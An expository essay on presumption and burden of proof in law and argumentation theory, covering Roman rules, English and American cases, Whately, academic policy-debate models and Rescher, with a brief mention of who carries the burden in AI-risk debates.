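# Presumption and Burden of Proof in Argumentation Theory, from Whately to Walton, and the Default in AI Risk Debates

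## What a burden of proof and a presumption do in an argument

People who disagree about something often also disagree about who has to make a case. Argumentation theory, the study of how people support and challenge claims with reasons, uses two concepts to analyze this second disagreement. The *burden of proof* is the duty to support a position with reasons or lose the point. A claim or an arrangement has a *presumption* in its favor when it stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. Lawyers developed both ideas long before argumentation theorists adopted them, and the legal versions are still the most detailed.

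Suppose Marta lent Joe £200 in March. Joe says he repaid her in cash in May, Marta says he never did, and neither has a receipt or a witness. Marta tells Joe to show that he paid, and Joe tells Marta to show that he didn't. If Joe carries the burden of proof, he has to hand over £200, perhaps for the second time, whereas if Marta carries it, she goes without the money, perhaps never having been repaid. The evidence is the same either way, and there is so little of it that the burden alone settles the matter. Debates on advanced AI involve the same dispute. Some people want developers to show that their systems are safe before they go further, and others want those who warn of disaster to show that there is a danger.

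A burden of proof matters only where there is doubt. *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, by the legal scholar Solum (1994), treats it as a rule for deciding under uncertainty and illustrates it with an injury claim. The plaintiff, the party who sues, has to show that the defendant's negligence more likely than not caused the injury. If the jurors are certain that it did, the plaintiff wins, whichever side has the burden. If they have learned nothing about the cause from the trial, the plaintiff loses. Between those extremes, the plaintiff wins only if the jurors think the claim is more likely true than not, so even odds are not enough. Marta and Joe are close to the case in which nobody has learned anything.

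Wexler and Effron (1984), in *Burden of Proof and Cause of Action*, illustrated the burden of proof with a traffic light that shows red and green at once. A driver has to stop, so the burden of proof is on the green light and the benefit of the doubt goes to the red. The two always go together, because every burden on one side is a benefit to the other. In their view the burden has little to do with proof and settles a question much as tossing a weighted coin would. They also claimed that the notion never arises in science, since a scientist never has to reach a conclusion before the evidence is conclusive. That is too strong, because scientists often have to advise governments early, but it does point to something peculiar to courts, where a judge has to decide the case, while two friends arguing at dinner can leave the matter open.

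A conclusion is *defeasible* if it is reasonable to accept for now but open to defeat by further information. Prakken and Sartor give an example in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. John and Mary are married and John lives in Amsterdam, so Mary presumably lives there too. If we then hear that Mary is working in Rome for two years, we withdraw the conclusion, although we made no mistake in drawing it. Presumptions are defeasible in this way, but they also assign a burden. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, define a presumption as a status of a claim, which indicates that the burden lies with anyone who would reject it. For example, if a woman rides off on a bicycle, we presume it is hers, and a bystander who calls it stolen must give a reason.

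A *prima facie case* (Latin for "at first sight") is one strong enough to win if it goes unanswered. Marta would have one if she found a message from June in which Joe promised to pay her by the end of the month. Joe could still answer it, for instance by showing that the promise was about some concert tickets. The *standard of proof* is how strong a case must be to discharge a burden. The June message might be enough to persuade a mutual friend to take Marta's side, but it would be far from enough to convict Joe of fraud.

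### The Roman rule and the presumption of innocence

The best-known rule for placing the burden of proof comes from the *Digest*, the collection of Roman legal opinion that the emperor Justinian ordered in the sixth century. In *Digest XXII, 3, 2*, the jurist Paulus places the burden on whoever affirms something, not on whoever denies it. The rule doesn't settle Marta's quarrel, because Joe affirms that he paid and Marta affirms that he owes her money. Wexler and Effron object to the rule for this reason, arguing that it is always a matter of choice whom the law treats as affirming.

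Hohmann (1999), in *Presumption in legal argumentation*, finds that the Romans put the burden of proof on the plaintiff because this seemed fairer, not because they believed plaintiffs told the truth less often than defendants. When fairness called for it, the jurists moved the burden. Someone whose membership of a clan was in dispute had to prove it, whether he was plaintiff or defendant, because he was better placed to find the evidence. A plaintiff who wanted back money paid by mistake normally had to prove that he had never owed it. But if the defendant denied receiving the money and was then shown to have received it, the defendant had to prove that the debt was real.

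The presumption of innocence is justified in the same way. Hohmann observes that courts convict more defendants than they acquit, so a presumption in favour of the accused can hardly be an estimate of how likely guilt is. The emperor Trajan defended it instead by comparing two mistakes. He held that nobody should be condemned on suspicion, because it was better to let a guilty man go unpunished than to condemn an innocent one.

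Some Roman presumptions had even less to do with likelihood. When nobody could tell where a married woman's property had come from, the jurist Quintus Mucius Scaevola held that it came from her husband or from someone in his power. A later jurist, Pomponius, thought that Scaevola wanted to avoid a disgraceful inquiry into the wife. The inference still has the typical form of a presumption, since it draws a conclusion about an uncertain fact (where the property came from) from an established one (that she holds it).

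A legal system also has to choose how much of a charge the presumption of innocence covers. In English law it once covered much less than the whole charge. The case note *Golden Thread of British Justice* quotes the older doctrine, under which the law presumed malice once the prosecution had proved a killing, and the prisoner then had to prove accident or necessity unless the evidence against him already showed it. In 1935 the House of Lords rejected that doctrine in the case of Reginald Woolmington, who admitted shooting his estranged wife but said he had done so by accident. The Lords held that the prosecution had to prove the intent as well as the act. The facts of the shooting were the same under either doctrine, but doubt about intent now counted against the prosecution instead of the prisoner.

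### Persuasion and production in one murder trial

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The *burden of persuasion*, fixed at the start, is the duty to have met the standard of proof by the end. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring enough evidence for a court to consider an issue at all. Its threshold is low. Prakken and Sartor list formulas for it ranging from a "scintilla of evidence" to evidence on which a jury could properly find for the party who brought it.

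In a criminal trial the two can lie on opposite sides, as they did in the Court of Appeal's *Rex v Yasar Hussain* (2026). In May 2025 a jury in Luton convicted Yasar Hussain of murdering David Dosa, who had died of a single stab wound to the neck. The stabbing took place inside Dosa's block of flats, and the only direct evidence of what happened came from Hussain. He told the jury that Dosa had hit him on the head with a walking stick and then struck him on the back. He said he had pushed Dosa and run, but had not stabbed him. His counsel nevertheless asked the judge to direct the jury on self-defence, in case the jurors disbelieved him about the stabbing. The judge refused, and Hussain appealed.

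Counsel's argument has force. Murder is an unlawful killing, the prosecution has to prove every element of murder, and killing in self-defence is lawful, so the prosecution had to disprove self-defence and the jury needed to hear about it. The Court of Appeal replied that the prosecution has to disprove self-defence only if the evidence raises a prima facie case of it. That evidence need not come from the accused, or even fit his story. In an earlier case the defendant said he had been elsewhere, and the evidence of self-defence came from the complainant's testimony. But the judges reasoned that here, even if Hussain's whole account was true, the only reasonable response to Dosa's blows was to back off or leave. A jury asked to consider self-defence would have had to guess at facts not in evidence. The court dismissed the appeal.

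Had there been a prima facie case of self-defence, the prosecution would have had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, and an undecided jury would have had to acquit. An accused person gets the benefit of the doubt about a defence only after some evidence has made it a real possibility, because a prosecutor cannot be expected to refute in advance every excuse a defendant might offer.

In civil cases, the party that has to produce evidence for a claim usually also has to persuade the court that it is true. In Prakken and Sartor's example, a man suing on a contract has to produce evidence that he made an offer and that the defendant accepted it, and he has to persuade the court of both. If the defendant replies that she was insane when she accepted, she takes on both duties for that claim, so he wins if the evidence on her sanity is evenly balanced. In a murder trial, by contrast, the accused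 would go free if the evidence on self-defence were evenly balanced.

### How strong a case has to be

Common-law courts mostly use three standards of proof, which they state in words, though some formal models assign them numbers. *Preponderance of the evidence*, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities, requires that the claim be more likely true than not. *Clear and convincing evidence* is a higher standard. *Beyond reasonable doubt* is the standard for criminal convictions.

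Parties fight over the standard of proof because it can decide the case. In the US Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives had sued a food distributor for unpaid overtime, and the company answered that they were outside salesmen, whom the overtime law exempts. Everyone accepted that the employer had to prove the exemption. The trial court required clear and convincing evidence, found that the company had not provided it, and ordered the company to pay. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough, and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the company could meet the easier standard. The justices explained that preponderance is the default in American civil cases because it divides the risk of error roughly equally between the parties. They keep the higher standard for special circumstances, such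 as when the government tries to take away someone's citizenship.

The standard of proof also determines how much it matters who has the burden. Under preponderance, the burden decides only ties and the rare case in which the court knows nothing. Under proof beyond reasonable doubt, it decides every case in which the accused is probably guilty but some reasonable doubt remains, which is a wide range. So Marta and Joe would need to agree on the standard as well as on who has the burden. The June message would probably end the argument if they agreed that the likelier story wins, but it would not if Marta had to leave no room for doubt.

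A standard of proof is hard to convey in words. English judges now commonly tell criminal juries that they must be "sure" of guilt, but *Are you sure?* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2026) discusses a survey that points to a serious risk that jurors take this to mean "absolutely certain". If judges struggle to convey a standard to a jury, people arguing without a judge can't assume that they share one.

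### What an account of burdens has to explain

Courts have rules for all of this and can enforce them. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) acknowledges controversy over how far the legal methods apply to ordinary conversation. Any account that tries to apply them there has to explain what sets the initial burden and what, if anything, shifts it.

A burden of proof can move for different reasons. Solum imagines a mother who leaves everything to one of her two sons. After her death one son, Tom, reads the will and burns it. Without a will the brothers would share equally, so Tom had a motive to burn it only if it favoured his brother. A court can infer that it did, and Tom now has to prove otherwise. In Solum's other case, a company shreds its files under a routine two-year policy, a few days before a rival sues it. The shredding is only weak evidence of what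 the files contained, but a court could still presume against the company, on the ground that it destroyed the evidence unreasonably, and make it prove its innocence. Tom's burden moves because of evidence about the will, while the company's moves because the law has adopted a policy about lost documents.

Theorists of argument have explained presumption and the burden of proof in different ways. Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century archbishop from whom most modern discussions start, gave the presumption to what already exists, whether an institution, a possession or a prevailing opinion. Academic policy debate, in which teams compete by arguing over a proposed change of policy, puts the burden on the affirmative side, which argues for the change. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher held that the more plausible claim stands until someone answers it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, also a philosopher,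 analysed presumptions as rules that tell people how to proceed when they must act but cannot establish the facts. Fred Kauffeld argued that the act of proposing something or accusing somebody obliges the speaker to give reasons. In pragma-dialectics, the theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst built around an ideal critical discussion, whoever advances a standpoint (a position for or against some proposition) must defend it when asked. In Douglas Walton's account, the main burden is set at the opening of a dialogue, and smaller burdens pass back and forth as the parties argue. Prakken, Sartor and others use formal models to determine, from the arguments already put forward, which side would lose if the discussion stopped there. Alfred Sidgwick, writing in 1884, doubted that a burden of proof exists outside institutions. He thought that where no authority can lay down the rules,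 nobody is obliged to prove an assertion, and laying the burden on someone else is only asking a favour.

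## Whately: what exists stands until a reason is given against it

Whately wrote *Elements of Rhetoric* to teach inexperienced writers how to argue. He was teaching at Oxford when it first appeared in 1828, became Archbishop of Dublin in 1831, and kept revising it until the seventh edition of 1846. His pages on presumption are mostly practical advice. He tells speakers to decide, before they begin, which side has the presumption and which has the burden of proof, and to point this out to the audience. They may still want to offer more proof than the other side can fairly demand, but then they should tell the audience they are doing so.

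Whately defines a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", which a challenger has to overcome with a sufficient reason. He warns against confusing this with "a preponderance of probability". The law presumes that a prisoner on trial is innocent, which means only that his accusers have to make their case and that he goes free if he can answer it. The presumption is not an estimate of how likely he is to be innocent, as Hohmann also observes. Nor does the court take his innocence for granted, since it would then have to release him at once. Likewise, a person in possession of property keeps it until a claimant establishes a better right, however likely or unlikely the possessor is to be the true owner.

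People who have the presumption can lose its advantage by forgetting they have it. Whately compares them to soldiers who could hold a fortress against any attack but march out to fight in the open and lose. Someone who faces an unsupported accusation should deny it and challenge the accuser to prove it. If he instead collects evidence of his own innocence, that evidence will often fall well short of certainty and may even make people suspicious. His audience then forgets that there is no evidence for the accusation.

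### From the courtroom to institutions and opinions

Courts enforce the presumptions of innocence and possession. Whately goes further and gives a presumption to every existing institution. He supposes that most institutions could be improved, but he holds that change is not good in itself, so anyone who demands a change should show cause for it. The critic has to show both that the institution causes some inconvenience and that a change for the better is possible. A tenant who complains that his building's heating is noisy, for example, still has to show that another system would be quieter.

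Whately also holds that there is a presumption against any "paradox", in the older sense of an opinion contrary to the common one. Nobody should expect people to give up a prevailing belief before they have heard a reason to. He does not think this makes paradoxes foolish. A false one deserves criticism for being false, not for being new, and a true one is all the more important because most people do not yet accept it.

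Since the presumption goes with what is established, it can change sides over time. When Jesus first claimed to be the promised deliverer, the burden of proof lay on him, and nobody had to believe him until he gave a reason. By the nineteenth century Christianity was established, and Whately held that the burden now lay on those who denied its divine origin. They had to suggest some conceivable way it could have arisen by human means, though they did not have to prove that it had. The sixteenth-century Protestant reformers had to give a reason for everything they changed in the Church, but not for what they left alone.

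The presumption can also differ from person to person. In a dispute between an Anglican and a Presbyterian, each has a presumption in favour of his own church, because neither should leave it without a sufficient reason. So the two sides of a disagreement need not share a default, although Whately writes as if they do in most of his other examples.

### Counter-presumptions

One presumption can also defeat another. In Whately's example, a reformer proposes to remove a restriction, and its defenders reply that there is a presumption against every change, so he has to give reasons. He grants this but argues that every restriction is in itself an evil, so there is also a presumption in favour of removing it unless it prevents a greater evil. He does not have to name any particular inconvenience, because a restriction's being unnecessary is reason enough to abolish it. The burden of proof shifts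 to the defenders, who now have to prove that the restriction is necessary, although neither side has brought any evidence about what it does.

In 1833 Whately spoke in the House of Lords in favour of a bill to remove the civil disabilities of Jews, the laws that denied them rights other subjects had. By this argument, defenders of the disabilities had a presumption because they were existing law, but the reformers also had one because the laws were restrictions. Whately cites the speech in the preface to the fifth edition of 1836, where he says he sees no ultimate danger to truth in fair discussion.

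Whately developed the theory as he revised the book. According to Godden and Walton, he introduced presumption and the burden of proof in the third edition, of 1830, and first used the idea of deference to explain them in 1846. Hansen's *Whately on Arguments Involving Authority* (2006) locates the new material in fourteen of the fifty-two paragraphs that the discussion had by then. A person, body or book has *authority*, in the sense that concerns Whately here, when there is a presumption in favour of its decisions. *Deference* is the habit of granting that presumption.

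A magistrate either has a right to obedience or does not, but this kind of authority, a claim to deference, can have any weight from the faintest presumption to infallibility. People who agree with a physician about a treatment have their own reasons for thinking it will work, whereas people who defer to her accept it only, or mainly, because she does. As Hansen shows, Whately thought that the degree of deference ought to depend on judgment but in practice often depends on odd feelings. People may defer to a man because he defends his opinions vigorously, because he is submissive, or because he defers to them, and they may not notice that they are doing so.

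Whately granted that the most eminent people in a field have a presumption in their favour on questions within it, but he gave two counter-presumptions. The first is that eminent people are likely to be jealous of anyone who claims to have discovered something they did not know, especially if it would replace much of what they have learned and taught. The second is that they tend to favour whatever makes them look most superior to outsiders. He thought the second often weighed as much as the presumption in the experts' favour, and sometimes more. Hansen finds the result perplexing, since Whately offers no reply to the counter-presumptions, and so the burden seems always to fall on the experts and never on the people who question them.

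### When the burden is an advantage

Having the presumption can harm a person. Whately describes a man who grows up in a Christian country, among people who regard "uninquiring assent" as a sign of commendable faith. He has probably never asked himself why he should believe. He begins to think about his religion only when somebody attacks it, and he starts with the objections because they are new to him. He tries to answer them all, and supposes that he has to give up the religion if he cannot.

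Whately follows the theologian Edward Hawkins in calling this a mistake in logic, because a view can have conclusive arguments for it and still face objections nobody can easily answer. He quotes Samuel Johnson's example of the old dispute over whether space is completely full or partly empty. Both views face objections, but one of them must be true. The first people to hear Christianity preached were better placed to avoid this mistake. Christianity was new to them and the presumption was against it, so they began by asking what grounds there were for accepting it. Whately thought that the Polynesian converts of his own day, who had asked the same question, often held their faith on more rational grounds than people who had inherited it.

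### The case for existing arrangements

Whately says little to justify the presumption in favour of what exists, beyond remarking that change is not good in itself, but the case for the presumption is strong. People rely on far more arrangements than they could defend from scratch. If each had to be justified on demand to survive, a complaint without reasons would be enough to bring down any arrangement whose defenders were busy or had forgotten why their predecessors set it up.

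Critics of an existing arrangement may disagree about what should replace it. Suppose a school day starts at nine, and one parent wants it to start at eight and another at ten. If nine o'clock lost by default, the school would have to choose another hour without either parent having given a reason for it. The new hour would then be the existing arrangement and would need defending in turn. Whately's rule avoids this and requires only that critics give a reason. Once they have given a good one, the defenders have to answer it.

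The case for this presumption is weaker with opinions. A school has to open at some hour, but people who have heard no good reason on either side of a historical question can leave it undecided instead of adopting the common view.

### Common sense as the only test

An arguer needs some way to tell which side has the presumption. Whately thought "a moderate portion of common-sense" was enough, once people considered the question. By 1846 he also held that presumptions vary in strength. Godden and Walton object that this leaves common sense as the only guide to which of two presumptions prevails, and Fred Kauffeld complains that Whately never gives clear criteria for what justifies a presumption.

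The reformer appeals to a presumption against restrictions, but nearly every law restricts somebody. If that presumption always overrode the one in favour of existing institutions, the latter would protect hardly any law. If it does so only sometimes, Whately needs a further consideration to decide when, and he does not supply one.

Walker, in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, suspects that the missing consideration was Whately's religion, and cites examples from church disputes. Whately held that infant baptism needed no defence, because the reformers had found the practice already in place. He held the same about government by bishops, and thought the theologian Richard Hooker had wasted an advantage by trying to prove that it went back to the apostles. But on purgatory, and on the Catholic practice of withholding the cup from the laity at communion, Whately put the burden on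 those who defended them by appeal to tradition. Here he relied on a different presumption, that anything essential to the faith will be clearly stated in Scripture.

Walker points out that theologians had treated tradition as an authority since the seventh century, so by the rule about established practices it should have had the presumption. And if Scripture is the test, infant baptism loses its presumption, because neither Christ nor the apostles commanded it. Whately could reply that the Church of England had dropped purgatory, so for Anglicans the established position was to do without it. But by the same reasoning Roman Catholics would have a presumption in its favour, and Whately puts the burden on them without qualification.

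The inconsistency is real, but it does not establish Walker's conclusion that Whately built the theory to justify his faith. Whately said that Christianity had originally carried the burden of proof, and that many Christians believed without good reasons. Walker also wrongly accuses him of thinking that a speaker can bring a sceptic to faith just by answering objections. Whately called it unwise to start with the objections, and recommended giving the direct evidence for Christianity even though he thought nobody had a right to demand it.

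### Sidgwick's objection

Sidgwick's doubt about burdens of proof outside institutions extends to presumptions. In *Fallacies* (1884), which Godden and Walton quote at length, he accepted that rules about presumption are convenient where an authority such as a court can lay them down. But he saw no reason why anyone in an ordinary argument should accept what another person or group happens to consider a fair presumption. In such an argument, a presumption in favour of prevailing opinion might be no more than an appeal to popularity.

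Whately also did not think there was a penalty for putting the burden of proof in the wrong place. The only consequence is that the assertion goes untested and an audience that wants the truth remains unconvinced.

Whately's own example of the Anglican and the Presbyterian supports Sidgwick, since neither has any reason to accept the other's presumption. An existing arrangement does have one advantage even without authority behind it, since it usually continues if nobody does anything. But the fact that it continues when an argument against it fails does not show that the critic had a duty to argue first. A defender of Whately has to find a source for that duty, and common sense cannot be that source if the parties disagree about what it recommends.

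### Whether the theory is legal or psychological

Scholars disagree about whether the law was ever the source of the theory. Douglas Ehninger, who edited a 1963 reprint of the book, credited Whately as the first to carry presumption and burden of proof from the law of evidence into argument in general. Hohmann doubts this, questioning whether Whately held the "legal" conception that textbooks attribute to him and arguing that this conception does not adequately describe how presumptions work in law. Godden and Walton tend to agree with him. The Roman cases in Hohmann's earlier work support his argument about the law, because the jurists placed the burden where it seemed fair, not to protect whatever already existed.

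J. Michael Sproule, who compared the editions in a 1976 article, argued that Whately moved from a mainly legal theory to an essentially psychological one. On this reading, presumption in the passages on deference depends on what an audience is already disposed to accept, and a speaker could use it to analyse his listeners. Gary Cronkhite had already described Whately's presumptions as existing in the minds of the audience, and *The Play Of Presumption* (2002) also describes Whately's final position as socio-psychological.

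The psychological reading fits Whately's pages on deference better than it fits the rest. He tells speakers to point out the presumption to listeners who may have overlooked it, and a presumption they have overlooked can hardly consist in their attitudes. Even when he discusses deference, he distinguishes what people feel from what they ought to feel. Both readings have a problem. If the theory is legal, Sidgwick can ask what authority stands behind it in ordinary conversation. If it is psychological, it may help a speaker predict what will persuade an audience, but it does not settle who ought to have to argue. Godden and Walton think this second problem makes the theory less useful as a standard for judging arguments.

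Foust (2025), in *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, thinks scholars have underrated Whately and, following Sproule, applies Whately's ideas to the 2018 US Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. Christine Blasey Ford testified that Kavanaugh had sexually assaulted her when they were both minors, and President Trump complained that the standard had become guilty until proven innocent. Foust argues that the hearing broke down because neither party acknowledged that several presumptions were in play, defended its own, or gave the audience a clear standard for judging. She recommends that each side identify how the other understands the presumption and the burden of proof, and openly compare that with its own view. That would probably have made the hearing easier to follow, but the senators would still have had to choose between a criminal court's presumption of innocence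 and another presumption better suited to an appointment.

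## The burden on the affirmative side in academic policy debate

Sidgwick complained that nobody in an ordinary argument has the authority to say where a presumption lies, but in a debate tournament the judge does. American universities have run policy debates for more than a century. In each round, an affirmative team defends a *resolution*, a sentence saying that a government should do something, and a negative team opposes it. One team has to win, so judges need a rule for rounds in which the arguments are evenly balanced, and traditionally the negative wins those rounds.

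*Forensics as Scholarship* (Goodnight and Mitchell, 2008) traces competitive debating, called forensics in the United States, from debates that universities arranged by contract for public audiences to tournaments, which suited the travel budgets of the Great Depression. Tournament practice first produced the stock-issues model, in which the affirmative has to establish every item on a fixed list. From the 1960s to the 1980s, theorists proposed several rival models, which differ on where the presumption lies.

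### One resolution and four issues

The *stock issues* are the points on which the affirmative must make a prima facie case. Rutledge (2000), in *Government's Defense of the Status Quo*, gives the version that beginners learn, in which the affirmative must find an inherent problem in the status quo, devise a plan that works, and prove that the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. These are three issues, or four if the problem and its cause are counted separately.

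Suppose the resolution is that a state should give every public-school pupil a free lunch. At present, pupils from poor families eat free if a parent fills in a form, and everyone else pays. The affirmative must first show a serious harm. It cites a survey that found 40,000 pupils who qualify for free lunches but don't get them, many of whom eat nothing until they go home.

The second issue is *inherency*. The affirmative must show that the present system causes the harm or cannot cure it. If one county had run out of forms, the state could print more and leave the system alone. The affirmative argues that any application system will miss parents who cannot read the form or are ashamed to send it in.

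Next, the affirmative needs a plan that works. Here the affirmative proposes that the state pay for all lunches out of general taxes and abolish the form. It still has to show that the hungry pupils would then eat, which is doubtful if some of them skip lunch because the queue is too long. Finally, the benefits have to outweigh the costs. The state would be buying lunch for well-off pupils too, and the negative will argue that the money should go to teachers.

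A case can fail on inherency alone. The negative might accept the survey, the plan and the affirmative's estimate of the cost, but produce a law the state passed last spring, under which schools will start enrolling pupils automatically from benefit records in September. The 40,000 will then get their lunches whether or not the state adopts the resolution. The affirmative has shown a real problem and a workable remedy but no reason to make this change, so it loses. It could reply that the benefit records miss some families, and the teams would then argue about how many.

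Inherency adds to the burden Whately placed on critics, since a debater must also show that the existing arrangement won't fix the problem by itself. Rutledge thinks this requirement grew out of the wording of resolutions. Coaches and students spent months choosing a single resolution for the whole year, and it almost always called for a significant change in existing policy, so the negative could defend the status quo.

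### Natural and artificial presumption

Ehninger and Brockriede, in *The Anatomy of a Dispute*, from their 1973 debate textbook, explain the negative's advantage with an example of two men at a bus stop. On a hot afternoon, Mr. N is standing in the only patch of shade when Mr. A arrives and says that the spot is rightfully his. N has the presumption because he already occupies the disputed ground. A has the burden of proof, so he must show both that N should not have the shade and that A should.

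They distinguish the burden of proof from the *burden of going forward*, the need to speak next. Once the affirmative has made a prima facie case, the negative has to answer it, then the affirmative has to repair it, and so on. If the debate were cut short, the winner would depend on when it stopped. The negative would win if the affirmative had only stated a claim, and the affirmative would win if it had made a prima facie case that the negative had not yet answered. But the burden of proof never passes to the negative. Once both sides have finished, the affirmative wins only if it is ahead, and a draw goes to the negative.

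They use *natural presumption* for the presumption that belongs to whatever already exists, such as a law or a custom. *Artificial presumption* is ground that people assign by agreement, as with the presumption of innocence. They insist that neither is a judgment of merit, so N has the presumption even if he has no right to the shade.

Rutledge defends natural presumption as a form of caution. He argues that an existing arrangement has at least shown that it can work, and that nobody can foresee every effect of replacing it, so the smallest change is the safest. He compares reform without a strong reason to opening up a Swiss watch because its ticking is annoying. He may be right, but this is an estimate of risk, which Ehninger and Brockriede exclude from the concept.

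The usual argument for an artificial presumption in the negative's favour is that it makes the debate fairer. The affirmative speaks first and last and chooses which plan to defend, so the negative wins ties as compensation. Rutledge found no statistics to show that speaking order affects results. He was writing about parliamentary debate, in which teams get a new resolution every round and fifteen minutes to prepare. The side defending the resolution had been losing about 60 per cent of rounds at most major tournaments, so if ties are meant as compensation, they should have gone to that side.

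Natural presumption usually favours the negative, as tradition does, because the affirmative usually attacks existing policy. Natural presumption and tradition conflicted in 1985, when CEDA, an American debate league, chose the resolution that the United States was justified in giving military support to non-democratic governments. The United States was already doing so. Rutledge, citing a 1986 article by Steven Brydon, reports that affirmative teams generally pointed to current policy, claimed the presumption, and told the negative to prove its case.

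Ehninger and Brockriede have no clear answer for such a round. They put the burden on whoever challenges the existing order, and they also say that this person advances the proposition. But in 1985 the affirmative advanced the proposition and the negative challenged the existing order. Their bus stop example doesn't settle which side has the burden, because A does both.

Gary Cronkhite had already chosen between the two in 1966. As Godden and Walton describe his view, whoever starts a dispute automatically gives the presumption to the position he attacks, whether or not it is established. The negative in 1985 could therefore have said nothing until the affirmative made a prima facie case. The rule is easy to apply, and nobody has to decide what the status quo is. Godden and Walton object that it makes presumption redundant, because the word then only describes the position of the side without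 the burden of proof. That is a fair objection to a theory of presumption, though a judge might not need the concept. A judge would have a more practical objection, that the rule determines who must make a case first but not who wins when both sides have made good ones.

### Testing a hypothesis or comparing policies

In the 1970s David Zarefsky, who directed the debate team at Northwestern University, proposed that a debate should test whether the resolution is true. A 2014 collection reprints his paper on the model, *Argument as Hypothesis-Testing*. The model compares debate to science, where researchers testing a drug start from the *null hypothesis* that it makes no difference. They reject the null only when their results would be very surprising if the drug had no effect. The conference paper *Presumptive Reasoning and the Pragmatics of Assent* (1998) treats this as presumption, since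 requiring very strong proof of the researchers' own hypothesis creates a heavy presumption for the null. In Zarefsky's model the judge likewise begins by doubting the resolution. The presumption would be against it even in a year like 1985, when the resolution described what the government was already doing.

According to Goodnight and Mitchell, debaters who used the model argued less about a plan's costs and benefits and more about what causes the problem and whether another remedy would work. For example, if automatic enrolment would feed the hungry pupils just as well, the affirmative has not shown that the state should feed *every* pupil free, even if nobody in the debate is proposing automatic enrolment. Negative teams took advantage of this by offering several alternatives at once, some of which contradicted each other, and the model became so closely associated with such tactics that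 theorists moved on from it.

The comparison with science also has a weakness unrelated to tactics. Goodnight and Mitchell allow that the evidence in a debate may be so mixed that withholding judgment for a while would be prudent. Scientists can often do that with little harm. But a tournament judge who withholds judgment has voted for the negative, and a legislature that does so has kept the application form for another year. A presumption against the resolution protects people from bad new policies but not from missing good ones.

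On the policy-comparison view, the judge acts like a legislator and asks which of two policies has the better balance of advantages and disadvantages. Presumption matters only when they are equal, and it then favors the smaller or less risky change. Inherency is no longer a separate test. The law on automatic enrolment removes most of the benefit of free lunches for everyone, but it doesn't defeat the proposal by itself. If some benefit remained (perhaps other pupils would stop teasing those who eat free) and the cost was low, the affirmative could still win.

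A smaller change is not always less risky. Deleting the question about food allergies from the lunch form would be a much smaller change than feeding every pupil for free, but it would be more dangerous.

### When the negative offers a counterplan

A *counterplan* is a rival proposal from the negative. Suppose the state has passed no law on automatic enrolment. The negative admits that the form leaves pupils hungry, but proposes that the state enrol them automatically instead of giving everyone a free lunch. In the earlier example, automatic enrolment was already law, so the negative won the round on inherency by defending the status quo. Here it would be a change, so neither team defends the present system.

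By proposing a counterplan, the negative has taken on the extra burden of showing that automatic enrolment would feed the pupils and that the counterplan is a reason to reject the affirmative's plan. It would not be a reason if the state could sensibly adopt both.

Suppose the judge cannot say which proposal is better. If ties go to the negative, the negative wins, even though it is no longer defending the present system, which is the usual reason for the rule. A judge who instead favours the smaller change has to compare each proposal with the present system. Under automatic enrolment most families would go on paying as before, so the negative still has the presumption. But if its counterplan had been to close the school kitchens and send every family a monthly grant, the affirmative's plan would have been the smaller change, and the affirmative would have won the tie. Rutledge cites Brydon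 for this possibility.

A judge testing the resolution as a hypothesis would vote for the negative team whichever of the two counterplans it offered, because an equally good alternative leaves the resolution unproved. Under Cronkhite's rule, each team can wait for the other to make a prima facie case for its proposal. Once both have done so, the rule gives the judge no further guidance.

### Liberal and conservative defaults

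Some debaters look for a presumption without considering existing policy. In Lincoln-Douglas debate, where two individuals usually argue about values, one topic was whether violent revolution is a just response to oppression. Pellicciotta, in *Presumption and Burden of Proof*, suggests that the negative side appeal to the sanctity of human life, so that anyone who would use violence has to justify it. But the affirmative could appeal to liberty and ask those who would leave people oppressed to justify that. To choose between these presumptions, a judge needs a view about which value matters more.

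G. Thomas Goodnight, who later wrote the history of debate with Mitchell, raised a similar difficulty about the presumption for existing policy. In *The Liberal and the Conservative Presumptions*, a paper for the 1979 SCA/AFA conference of American argument scholars (proceedings published in 1980), he asked why presumption should favour "concrete values and permanence". Brydon, quoted by Rutledge, read him as doubting that the conservative course carries the least risk, and as suggesting an artificial presumption to set against the natural one.

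In the lunch debate, a conservative may see most of the risk in the new programme, because taxes will rise and the state will find it hard to withdraw a benefit that families rely on. A liberal, in the American sense, may see most of the risk in the present system, because a child who goes hungry for a year can't get that year back. Both can accept that a judge in doubt should choose the safer course, but they disagree about which course is safer. Better evidence might not settle the disagreement, because they also differ over how bad each outcome would be.

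This doesn't establish a presumption in favour of change, which would give no basis for choosing between free lunches and monthly grants. Ehninger and Brockriede's natural presumption has one advantage here, since the liberal and the conservative can at least agree on which system exists. But Ehninger and Brockriede said that a system's existence is no evidence that it is good, so the liberal can ask why the existing system should win the tie.

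## Rescher: the more plausible claim stands until it is answered

Nicholas Rescher gives the presumption to the most plausible of the competing claims, which stands until somebody shows that another is more plausible. An arrangement does not get the presumption just because it exists. Rescher developed this account in *Plausible Reasoning* (1976) and *Dialectics* (1977), and returned to it in *Presumption and the Practices of Tentative Cognition* (2006). He is more concerned with how people find out what is true than with how they choose policies. His model for inquiry is the formal disputation, a medieval university exercise in which a proponent defends a thesis, an opponent attacks it, and a *determiner* presides and decides the outcome.

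### Two burdens

Rescher thinks people use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The *probative burden* falls on whoever makes the initial assertion and stays there throughout the dispute. The *evidential burden* is the need to reply once the other side has produced strong enough evidence. Like Ehninger and Brockriede's burden of going forward, it can pass back and forth many times.

A prima facie case shifts the evidential burden to the other side. Suppose a man says that his neighbour's dog dug up his tulips. If he has no evidence, the neighbour can doubt him without giving a reason. But if he has found paw prints leading from the flower bed to a gap in her hedge, she has to answer, or his claim stands for the time being. She might reply that she and the dog were away all weekend, and then he has to answer. He keeps the probative burden throughout, so if her evidence offsets his,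 he has not met it.

Godden and Walton connect this with the argument from ignorance, since a claim stands when nobody has produced evidence against it. Such arguments are often bad (nobody has disproved ghosts, so there are ghosts). Rescher avoids the usual mistake by requiring evidence for the claim first, so the neighbour's silence counts against her only after the man has found the paw prints.

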